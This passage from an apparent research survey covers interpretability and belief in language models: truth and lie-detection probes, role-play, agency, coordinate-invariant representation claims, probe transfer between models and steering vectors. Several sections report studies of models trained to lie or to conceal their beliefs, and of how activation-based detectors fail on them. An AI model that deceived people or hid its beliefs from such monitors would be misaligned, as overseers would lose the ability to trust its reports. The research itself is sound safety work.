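| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
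| Facts, including some where the model is told to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All but the last of these probes usually rated a wrong sum that obeyed the instruction as more truthful than a right sum that disobeyed it, so they were partly tracking obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the sums is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best with the characters. They expect that other confounding properties remain to be found.

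Even this probe may detect what is true rather than what the assistant believes. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the two have the same labels in their data. Only questions that the assistant gets wrong could separate them.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on beliefs that a model conceals. Cooney used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified the hidden beliefs in their written reasoning and on new tasks. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were readable there. Cooney concludes that current detectors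 can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Who has the belief?

Suppose a model is given the text "Anna thinks the cup is blue; it is red." It should answer "red" when asked what colour the cup is, and "blue" when asked what colour Anna would say it is. A good probe might find both colours in the activations, and each guides the model's output for a different question. Whether the model "believes the cup is blue" therefore depends on whose belief we are asking about.

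| Possible believer | The cup | The earth, while the model plays a flat-earther |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No belief about this cup | Round, as a standing belief |
| One run of the model | Red, and that Anna thinks it is blue | Possibly both, for different purposes |
| The assistant character | Red | Round, if the assistant persists during role-play |
| Someone in the text | Blue, for Anna | Flat, for the flat-earther |

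A model's weights are the same in every conversation, so they can't contain a belief about a cup that appears in only one. At most, they can contain a disposition to treat what a narrator says as fact. If two users' prompts describe the cup on the table as different colors, attributing both beliefs to the weights would mean that the weights contain a contradiction, although neither conversation does.

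We also have to decide who the believer is before we can apply the coherence criterion. "The cup is blue" and "the cup is red" conflict if one believer holds both, but not if Anna believes the first and someone else believes the second.

Anna and the flat-earther are both people in a text, but they affect the output differently. Anna need never speak, and the model can use her belief as one more fact about the world. The flat-earther's supposed beliefs determine what the model writes, perhaps for many pages. Those beliefs may well meet the criteria of coherence and use, and even accuracy on everyday subjects, since a flat-earther still knows that Paris is in France. If nothing in the model apart from this role treated the earth as round, there would be little reason to deny that the model as a whole believes the earth is flat.

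In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected statements that each figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the ether. They measured how truth probes scored these statements, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert each statement, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false statement.

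System prompts, in-context examples and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers all changed what the models said far more than they changed the probe scores. Fine-tuned models often gave up a false claim under challenge while staying in character. A method called Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on reflections in the character's voice, had larger effects. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

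| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false statements from the other two, including denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Still, the first row fits the idea that ordinary role-play leaves the model's own view mostly unchanged. The other rows suggest that some training changes that view as well as what the model says.

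Von Klinski and colleagues define the default assistant as the believer. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say when it had no reason to lie, even if the statement fits the character the model is playing. Under this definition the flat-earther's sincere "the earth is flat" is a lie. Their practical reason is that a user who reads the sentence is exposed to the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. Someone writing a novel with the model's help would choose the character as the believer, because they would want to know whether the flat-earther had said anything out of character.

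In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead thinks that a user talks to an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If one server handles the first half of a conversation and another handles the second, the user has talked to a single entity. Two simultaneous conversations involve two entities, even on the same server, and the entities can disagree about the cup. This view explains beliefs that a model acquires from a prompt, but it doesn't determine whether the entity in a role-play conversation is the assistant or the flat-earther.

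### Does agency depend on a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument about agency, which it defines as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. It takes four properties of agents from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argues that whether a system has each one depends on a prior choice.

An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on how the person is using it. For a learning program, the boundary might contain the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that moving this boundary changes important quantities, including which behaviour is best for the agent.

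An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. One formal method identifies agents from a diagram of causes and effects, but whether it finds one depends on which variables the diagram includes, even when each choice of variables is reasonable.

The property that matters most is having a goal, but goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of keeping it there, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by maximising a numerical reward, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every behaviour earns the same amount. To separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple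 or that help explain the system.

Finally, an agent must adapt, meaning that its experience influences what it does. Whether a program adapts depends on which changes count. For example, a program that follows a fixed table of actions for every situation adapts if it only has to change its actions as the situation changes, but not if the table itself has to change.

A frame of reference for agency consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for recognising goals and a standard for adaptation. Each determines whether a system has one of the four properties that agency requires, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame. This conclusion follows only if the choices that make up the frame are at least partly independent. If every choice that gave a system a goal also stopped it from counting as adaptive, for example, the system would not be an agent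 in any frame, so its status would not depend on the frame.

Abel and colleagues say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their main claim, and they leave both for later research. For a network, we know exactly which changes of coordinates leave the outputs unchanged. Without something similar for agency, we can't say which frames are acceptable or which conclusions hold in all of them. The argument also shows only that some frames give different answers, not that the choice between them is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Dennett's test would then exclude the rock, because saying "it wants to be at the bottom" adds nothing to what we can already predict from the slope of the hill.

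### From agency to belief

The point about boundaries applies to belief almost unchanged, because deciding whether the believer is the weights, the conversation or the flat-earther means choosing a boundary. That choice also affects where we locate the source of an action. If we count the instruction "You are a staunch flat-earther" as part of the believer, the claim that the earth is flat comes from within the believer. If we count only the weights, the instruction acts on the model from outside, much as the wrecking ball acts on the wall.

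Adaptation corresponds to changing one's mind in response to evidence. When a model reads "it is red" and stops describing a cup as blue, its weights stay the same and it applies the same function to a longer text. This counts as correcting a belief if we attribute the belief to the conversation, but not if we attribute it to the weights.

The argument about goals matters most for belief, because we infer beliefs and goals together. A model that says "The earth is flat" might believe it and want to tell the truth, or might believe the earth is round and want to play a part. We can't tell which from that sentence alone, but further behaviour can help. If the model drops the claim as soon as someone questions it, the second description fits better. An interpreter could keep the first description by adding a desire to agree with whoever spoke last, but each such addition makes the description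 longer and, by Dennett's standard, a worse account of the pattern.

Belief also has a constraint that Abel and colleagues do not address in their argument. Once we have settled who believes what, whether a belief is true or false does not depend on the interpreter. If Anna believes that the cup is blue but it is red, she is wrong in every frame that attributes this belief to her.

### Realism, quasi-belief and behaviour

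Goldstein and Levinstein defend a more realist view. They ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it is disposed to act on them as beliefs and desires require. On this view, the answer depends on how the model works, not on who is interpreting it. A realist can still accept that we must say who the believer is. We must also say whose height we are measuring, but this makes neither height nor belief relative to an observer. Goldstein and Levinstein's case is stronger for representation than for action. They think language models' behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire require, but they do not consider the data decisive.

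Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief avoids the question of what real belief requires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes it. This lets researchers discuss what a model quasi-believes about the cup even if they disagree about whether it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the notion is too broad. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turned people's statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them, and Congdon feels that its difference from a language model is more than one of degree. A defender can reply that interpreting ELIZA as curious soon fails, because it doesn't use the answers as a curious listener would, whereas interpreting a language model as having beliefs and desires continues to predict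 what it will say. This is a good reason to take some quasi-beliefs more seriously than others, but it doesn't fully answer Congdon because the difference is still one of degree.

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model can't settle what it believes without extensive study of its behaviour. They distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act on this throughout a trial, without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, extend to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much the same criteria as belief. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell which one a model has, we could change the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what it does. For instance, we could ask the flat-earther to plan a real flight from Sydney to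 Santiago. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can make such a fine distinction, though they think internal methods are worth pursuing alongside behavioural ones.

Their test is not conclusive either, because some philosophers hold that a person's beliefs can be fragmented, with different ones active in different contexts. A model that stopped treating the earth as flat when planning a flight might have accepted that the earth is flat without believing it, or might have believed it only in conversation.

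Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments combine internal and behavioural evidence, which turn out to be only loosely related. The models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended statements with a probe score one standard deviation above the average about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for those one standard deviation below. The model that had undergone Open Character Training defended most of its character's false claims and reasoned from them, although its probe scores had moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. This model had acquired many of the character's beliefs if belief is what a system will defend and act on, but mostly had not if belief requires an internal mark of truth, unless the probe was measuring the wrong thing. Better probes could settle whether the internal mark had changed, but not which definition of belief to use.

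## What all acceptable frames agree on

Two definitions of belief can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and so can two probes, two dictionaries or two mappings to an algorithm. Some claims about a network might still hold under every acceptable change of description, just as a car gains on a lorry at 20 km/h for every observer, and these would be facts about the model itself.

Facts that hold in every acceptable frame are the best case for claims that need no frame of reference. The argument's weak point is that these facts depend on which changes of frame we accept. It also applies mainly to coordinates, since no rule converts the results for one reader or theory of belief into the results for another.

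### Accepting every smooth change

One proposal for interpretability without coordinates allows any smooth, reversible change to a layer's activations, including bending and twisting as well as rotating and stretching. The neighbouring steps compensate for the change, as they do with an invertible matrix.

Acceptable frames all agree on very little. Near any activation, the step from one layer to the next is almost linear, so a matrix (the Jacobian) can describe how small changes in one layer affect the next. By changing coordinates in both layers, we can turn this matrix into any other matrix of the same size and rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the next layer can move, and it is the only local property that no change of coordinates can alter. For example, if a layer has 512 entries but the next layer depends on them only through 22 numbers, the rank is at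 most 22 in every coordinate system.

Acceptable frames agree on slightly more when we consider more than one activation. Suppose a function of the numbers 1 to 5 gives one result for 1, 2 and 3 and another for 4 and 5. Renaming its inputs and results can't turn it into a function that groups four numbers together and leaves one out. For smooth functions, a smooth change of coordinates can change the size of a group, since it can stretch a short line into a long one, but it preserves some features of the group's shape. If the activations that lead to a certain output form a closed loop, they form a closed loop in all coordinates. Topology is the study of properties that survive this kind of bending and stretching.

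Most findings in interpretability don't survive every smooth change of coordinates. If a set of reviews all have different activations, some smooth change will move the positive ones to one side and the negative ones to the other, and another will mix them up. If all such changes are permitted, "a linear probe can read sentiment from layer 20" is not a fact about the model. Sparsity doesn't survive either, because we can always choose coordinates in which a layer's function is sparse. The proposal's own author guessed that low-rank structure would account for a bit less than half of interpretability and topology for a small further part, and concluded that something has to restrict the permitted changes.

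According to Yao and colleagues, the more changes we treat as mere redescription, the fewer quantities stay the same. For example, suppose four activations lie in a plane at P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0), R = (3, 0) and S = (0, 1). If we accept only rotations and shifts, P and Q are always 1 apart. If we also accept changes of scale, that distance can change, but Q and S are still equally far from P. If we also accept stretching one direction more than another, those two distances can differ, but Q is still a third of the way from P to R. If we also accept bending, we can say only that the four activations are different.

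### What identical outputs determine

A less arbitrary way to choose the permitted changes is to ask what a model's outputs leave open. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, answer this for the final layer, where a language model multiplies its last activation h by a matrix W to get a score for each token. Suppose a second model has final activations h′ and a matrix W′, and gives every token the same score as the first model for every input x:

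W′h′(x) = Wh(x).

Lee and Kondor prove that there is then exactly one invertible matrix G such that

h′(x) = Gh(x) for every x, and W′ = WG⁻¹.

The theorem requires both final activations to have the same number of entries, d, and to vary in all d dimensions across the inputs. Each matrix must also have rank d, so that any change in the activation changes the scores.

An example with two-entry activations shows how the proof works. In the first model, the final activation is (a, b) and the weights are (1, 0) for "good" and (0, 1) for "bad", so the scores are a and b. In the second model, the activation is (p, q) and the weights are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the scores are p + q and 2q. If the two models give the same scores, then q = b/2 and p = a − b/2 for every input. The scores of two tokens are therefore enough to determine a single linear rule that converts the first model's activation into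 the second's. With d entries, the proof uses d tokens whose weight vectors are linearly independent.

Many models add a constant to each token's score. The activations can then also differ by a fixed shift, so the rule becomes an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If we know only that the probabilities match, the scores might differ by an amount common to all tokens, because softmax cancels it out. Comparing differences between scores removes this amount and leads to the same conclusion under slightly stronger conditions.

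The earlier algebra showed that an invertible matrix can change the coordinates before a linear step without changing the result. This theorem gives the converse for the final layer, where models with identical scores can differ only by such a matrix. In statistical terms, the outputs identify the representation up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues published a result of this type in 2021. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues restate it in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) and note that a model like GPT-2 easily meets the main condition, since it has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries in its final activation.

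If the theorem applies, any linear probe on one model's final layer has a counterpart on the other's that gives the same reading for every input. "A linear probe can read sentiment from the final layer" is therefore true of both models or of neither, and in that sense it is objective. But the proof also shows that we can calculate the final activation from the scores, so anyone with the full list of scores and the matrix W could run the same probe without looking inside the model. The claim is independent of the coordinates because it is a claim about the model's behaviour.

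There is no such theorem for earlier layers. Lee and Kondor suggest that middle layers may have different or only approximate symmetries, and Nielsen and colleagues call the problem open. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks with identical outputs but almost unrelated similarity tables, which is a reason not to expect the same result in earlier layers.

### Probes that work in any coordinates

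If a family of probes can read a property in one set of coordinates but not in another, its failure to find the property may be due to the coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore ask which families avoid this problem. They set two requirements. First, for every probe in the family, the family must also contain one that gives the same readings after any affine change of coordinates. Second, every probe in the family must be a weighted sum of the same finite set of fixed functions. This keeps the probes "shallow", meaning too limited to learn any task from scratch.

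They prove that a family meets both requirements only if it consists of all polynomials up to some degree, or is the trivial family whose only probe always returns zero. Degree 1 gives the linear probes. Degree 2 adds products of two entries, such as the ab in a + b − 2ab, the expression we used to check whether two bits differed.

The proof uses shifting and rescaling to rule out everything except polynomials. If a family contains f(h), it also contains f(h + t) and the difference between them. Dividing that difference by t and letting t shrink gives the derivative of f, so the family must contain that too. A family that is built from finitely many functions and contains all its own derivatives can include only polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and their products and sums. But rescaling h turns eʰ into e²ʰ, e³ʰ and so on, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others. A family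 with one exponential would therefore need infinitely many functions, and the same is true of sines and cosines, which leaves only polynomials. Mixing the entries of h in a single polynomial of the highest degree then produces all the others of that degree, and taking derivatives produces the lower ones.

The degree a property requires is thus the same in all affine coordinates. In the Othello network, "mine" needs degree 1. "Black" is the product of "mine" and whose turn it is, so a probe that combines those two readings needs degree 2, however the coordinates are stretched or rotated. In Lee and Kondor's grammatical example, singular is +1 and plural is −1, so a verb agrees with its subject when the product of their values is +1. They took readings from simple probes on both words in Pythia 410M and trained further probes to combine the readings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is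 perfect, a linear combination scored 0.755 and a simple degree-2 combination scored 0.955.

The word "only" in the theorem depends on the definition of a shallow family. ReLU probes with ten hidden units also work in any affine coordinates, because their first-layer weights can compensate for the change of coordinates. These probes don't form a family of the required kind, because adding two of them can give a probe with twenty units. The simple degree-2 probes that did well on agreement are excluded for the same reason, although they are polynomials. The theorem gives a good argument for polynomial probes but doesn't show that other small probes are artefacts of the coordinates.

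Lee and Kondor also predict that the degree depends on the task, not on the layer or network, and they report the same degree at every layer they tested for five logical tasks. Their design made this result almost inevitable, because they first extracted the truth of each simple statement and then measured the degree needed to combine the results, which is a matter of logic. If a layer had already computed whether two statements differ and stored the answer in a separate direction, a probe applied directly to its activations would need only degree 1.

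Fitting a probe can also reintroduce a dependence on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that stretching the coordinates changes the usual penalty on large probe weights, while rotating them does not. Two analysts who fit the same family of linear probes to differently stretched copies of one model may therefore get different readings.

### What two models share through their probes

Real models rarely have identical scores, and many have final activations of different widths. Lee and Kondor's other theorem requires less. If a bank of linear probes for one model and a bank for another can produce exactly the same readings across all inputs, then the models share the same activation space once the probe-invisible directions are removed from each. These are the directions along which an activation can move without changing any reading.

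For example, suppose an activation has three entries, for sentiment, genre and length, and the bank has probes only for sentiment and genre. Length is invisible to the bank, so we treat activations that differ only in length as the same, which leaves two dimensions. In the proof, we label each activation with the list of its readings from the bank. Activations with the same list differ only in invisible directions, and an input gets the same list in both models, so the lists give exactly one way to match one model's remaining dimensions with the other's.

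This match doesn't depend on coordinates or on the size of either model, but it does depend on the bank. Adding a probe for length would leave three dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the banks agree, which has to be tested experimentally for any particular pair of models.

Lee and Kondor tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models from different companies whose activations have 3,584 and 4,096 entries. They trained eleven probes on Qwen for properties such as toxicity and sentiment. They then ran both models on about 21,000 unlabeled texts and fitted a linear map from Mistral's activations to the directions that the Qwen probes use. With this map, they applied the Qwen probes to Mistral's activations on new texts. As a control, they did the same with a copy of Qwen with random weights. The scores use the same scale as before.

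| Property | Qwen's own activations | Moved to Mistral | Moved to a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Attempts to get around safety training | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content that breaks moderation rules | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The probe for sentiment worked almost as well after the move, but the one for attempts to evade safety training lost most of its advantage over guessing. Lee and Kondor therefore claim only that the probes are partly portable. They also found that simple word counts do well on some of these datasets when the same telltale words appear in training and testing, so some of the shared structure may reflect vocabulary.

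The experiment is weak evidence for the theorem about identical outputs. The theorem covers the final layer, but Lee and Kondor took activations from three-quarters of the way through each model, and the difference in width alone means the theorem can't apply exactly. The results also depended on which Qwen layer the probes came from. Probes from layer 7 averaged about 0.6 on Mistral, whichever Mistral layer they were applied to, while probes from Qwen's last layer averaged over 0.9.

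Another comparison shows that the models share more than a given bank captures. Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of the bank and then transferred a probe for them to Mistral. The probe scored 0.68 when they used only the directions the bank covers, and 0.93 when they used a linear map between the complete activations. They consider the lower score useful because an engineer can tell from it that the bank doesn't cover this property. But the higher score matters more for determining what the two models have in common, because the smaller shared space depends on which probes Lee and Kondor happened to include.

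### Nearly identical outputs

Trained models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly identical outputs need not have nearly equivalent activations. They measure the difference between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the models agree completely.

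The construction starts with a classifier whose final activations form one cluster per label, each lying near the direction of that label's weights. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the weights rearranged to match. Making all the weights longer makes both classifiers more confident in the same answers, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The clusters stay where they are, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, increasing the length of the weights from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for equivalent representations, never rose above 0.001.

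Lee and Kondor, however, prove that if two models' scores are close, a linear map relates their final activations with a small error, provided the matrix that produces the scores responds reasonably strongly to every direction. The two results are compatible because closeness in scores is a much stricter requirement than closeness in probabilities. Suppose one model gives an absurd next word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. The logarithms differ by almost 14, a large gap in scores, but the word adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Most words are absurd in most contexts, so two models can produce nearly the same text and still differ on thousands of such scores.

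Nielsen and colleagues propose another distance between outputs that accounts for these unlikely answers, and they prove that a small value does guarantee similar representations. The guarantee is weak for large models. For a final activation with 4,096 entries, it is uninformative unless the distance is below 1/8,192.

They also looked for the problem in trained networks. Two image classifiers with the same design, each with only two entries in its final activation, had almost equal losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. But the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were far from identical. This result is good evidence that equally accurate networks can have different representations, but little evidence about networks that behave almost identically.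 In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

We therefore have to define "the same behaviour" before we can infer anything about the activations from it. Two models can count as equivalent if we compare only the text they write but not if we compare every score, and the linear map is guaranteed only under the stricter definition.

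### Whether different models converge

Researchers can also look for frame-independent claims empirically, by training many different models and seeing what they have in common. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as follows: networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even between models of images and models of text, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, some structure would stay the same across architectures, training data and random seeds, as well as across coordinates.

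Models of different widths have no coordinates in common, so researchers compare them using a shared set of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains the main measure that Huh and colleagues used. For each input, researchers list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculate the share that appears in both lists. With k = 10, two lists with four inputs in common score 0.4. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. A cat photograph might have the same two nearest neighbours in both models, at distances 1 and 2 in one and 1 and 50 in the other, and the score with k = 2 would still be 1. In Huh and colleagues' idealised theory, however, converging models should agree on the distances as well.

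Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, a comparison that keeps the best score among all pairs of layers gives deeper models more chances to score well. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). They shuffled which input in one model goes with which in the other to estimate how high each score would be by chance. After this correction, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for three measures of overall similarity but remained for measures based on neighbours. Even among close neighbours, agreement on which inputs were near rose with model size, but agreement on how near they were did not. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models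 is limited to the overlap of neighbours.

The choice of permitted changes can also make the hypothesis true or false. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues about measures that ignore every invertible linear map. Such a measure can't distinguish two networks if their activations have at least as many entries as there are inputs and the activations of different inputs are linearly independent. For example, if we compare two networks on three texts and the first network's activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then the matrix whose columns are the second network's activations maps the first set exactly onto the second. This works for any second network whose three activations are linearly independent, including an untrained one. With 4,096 entries per activation, a linear match is informative only if we use more than 4,096 texts. Lee and Kondor used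 21,000, which is enough, and their failure to move most probes to a random network is further evidence that their match was not automatic.

At the other extreme, if only rotations and shifts count as redescription, convergence requires models to agree on every distance. Yao and colleagues think models with different widths, tokenisers and training objectives generally can't do this. Neighbour overlap lies between these extremes, but it still depends on the coordinates, as Cain's experiment with stretched activations showed.

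Yao and colleagues note that the claim also depends on which inputs are tested. Two models might place the same holiday photographs close together but differ on X-rays. The best-supported version of the hypothesis is therefore that, on the inputs tested, larger models are more alike in which inputs they place close together, with closeness measured in each model's own coordinates.

Even complete agreement between models would not settle what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. Models that learn from similar photographs and web pages can pick up the same accidental correlations. If every large model had a state that responded both to cats and to cushions with cats printed on them, the models would agree, but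 their agreement wouldn't show whether that state represented cats or a cat-like appearance.

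## What a fully stated representation claim contains

Whether models converge, whether two activations are similar and whether a probe can find a property all depend on choices that researchers often leave unstated. The obvious remedy is to state them, and two proposals from 2026 describe how. Yao and colleagues start from geometry and want a claim to state which changes of coordinates leave it true. Joshi and colleagues start from causal inference and want a claim to state what the study measures and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish.

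### Four parts and two conditions

For Yao and colleagues, a complete claim has four parts:

- an equivalence group G, the set of changes to the activations that count as mere redescription;
- a kind of object M, such as an arrow, a line or a probe, with a rule for how each change in G alters objects of that kind;
- a procedure F that produces the object from the activations;
- a property P that the claim asserts of the object.

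If φ is the function that turns inputs into activations, the claim is that P(F(φ)) is true.

Suppose a researcher averages a network's layer 20 activations on positive film reviews and subtracts the average on negative ones, which gives an arrow. The researcher does the same with book reviews and claims that the two arrows are parallel. F is the subtraction of averages, M consists of pairs of arrows, and P is "parallel". The researcher can choose G to be all affine maps that replace every activation h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift.

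The first condition is that, for every change g in G and every object m in M,

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

Changing the coordinates and then running the procedure must give the same object as running the procedure and then changing the coordinates. The property must also be true of the changed object exactly when it is true of the original. The example meets both conditions. Each average becomes A times the old average plus t, and t cancels in the subtraction, so an arrow v becomes Av. An arrow that was twice the other therefore remains twice the other.

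The second condition is that G must include every change the architecture already permits. If a change γ to the weights alters no output but changes the activations by ρ(γ), ρ(γ) must be in G. Such changes can alter the cosine between two of an attention head's keys, so a claim about that cosine can't meet both conditions.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition is easy to meet, since one can shrink G until the claim satisfies it. They therefore judge a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. The second condition limits how much one can shrink G.

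A claim must state the procedure separately because two procedures can produce the same kind of object but respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose the activations vary mostly in their first entry. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, will return the first axis. If we divide every first entry by 100, it may return the second axis instead, even though the change only shrank the first axis and did not turn it. A difference of averages would have changed in the same way as the activations, with its first entry divided by 100.

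The table follows Yao and colleagues in sorting some common measurements by the changes that leave them the same. Similarities are affine maps that can only rotate, reflect, shift or scale everything by one factor. Isometries are similarities that don't scale.

| Quantity | Affine maps | Similarities | Isometries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of a subspace | Same | Same | Same |
| Whether one subspace contains another | Same | Same | Same |
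| Cosine between two arrows | Can change | Same | Same |
| Which activations are nearest neighbours, by distance | Can change | Same | Same |
| Subspace of greatest variation | Can change | Same | Same |
| Length of an arrow, or distance between activations | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Can change | Can change | Same |

The row on cosines applies only to arrows, meaning differences between activations. Shifting all activations by the same vector leaves the arrows unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two activations. For example, shifting (1, 0) and (0, 1) by (1, 1) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. A cosine between activations therefore also depends on where zero is, unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation.

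Most analyses have several steps, and a later step can't always remove an earlier step's dependence on the frame of reference. SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks, first keeps the directions of greatest variation in each network and then compares them in a way that is unaffected by affine maps, such as stretching. But stretching the data before the first step can change which directions are kept, so the final result may still change.

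### Probes and displacements

A linear probe and a displacement, which researchers add to an activation to change the model's output, transform differently under a change of coordinates. They are easy to confuse because software stores both as lists of numbers, with one number for each entry of the activation.

Take the probe w = (2, 3), the displacement v = (0, 1) and the matrix D from the earlier examples, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The displacement is a difference between activations, so it becomes Dv. The probe must become wD⁻¹ to give the same readings.

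| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Displacement | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Their product | 3 | 3 |
| Their cosine | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The product is how much adding the displacement raises the probe's reading, and it is the same in both columns. The cosine has no such meaning because it depends on which of two equivalent networks we use.

Using the probe as a displacement causes a more practical problem. In the original coordinates, adding (2, 3) to an activation raises the probe's reading by 2×2 + 3×3 = 13. In the new coordinates, adding (2, 1), which is (1, 1) in the original coordinates, raises it by only 5. The instruction "push the activation along the probe" therefore describes different interventions in two equivalent networks. Yao and colleagues cite a paper by Bhalla and colleagues that adds both probe weights and steering vectors (displacements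 meant to change a model's behaviour) to activations, and compares their directions by cosine.

Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts probes into displacements correctly in all coordinates is the one that turns every probe into zero. To see why in two dimensions, suppose a rule turns the probe (1, 0), which reads only the first entry, into the displacement (p, q). Doubling the second entry of every vector doesn't change the probe, so it can't change the displacement either. Therefore q = 2q, and q = 0. Adding the first entry to the second also leaves the probe unchanged, but it turns (p, 0) into (p, p), so p = 0 as well.

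We can convert between a probe and a displacement once we choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. If G contains only isometries, the ordinary dot product is enough, since rotations change probes and displacements in the same way. If G also allows scaling, their directions still change in the same way, but doubling all activations doubles a displacement and halves a probe. It is therefore reasonable to compare the direction of a probe with that of a displacement in the residual stream, where the changes that normalisation permits preserve angles. The length of the displacement must be set separately. A method called Inference-Time Intervention scales it to the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction, so it doubles if all activations double.

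Other steering methods treat length less consistently. Yao and colleagues point out that Contrastive Activation Addition gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length but does not adjust lengths between layers, although activations grow from layer to layer. An earlier method, Activation Addition, does not adjust the length of its vectors at all. "Steering with a coefficient of 2" therefore means a different amount of steering in each method.

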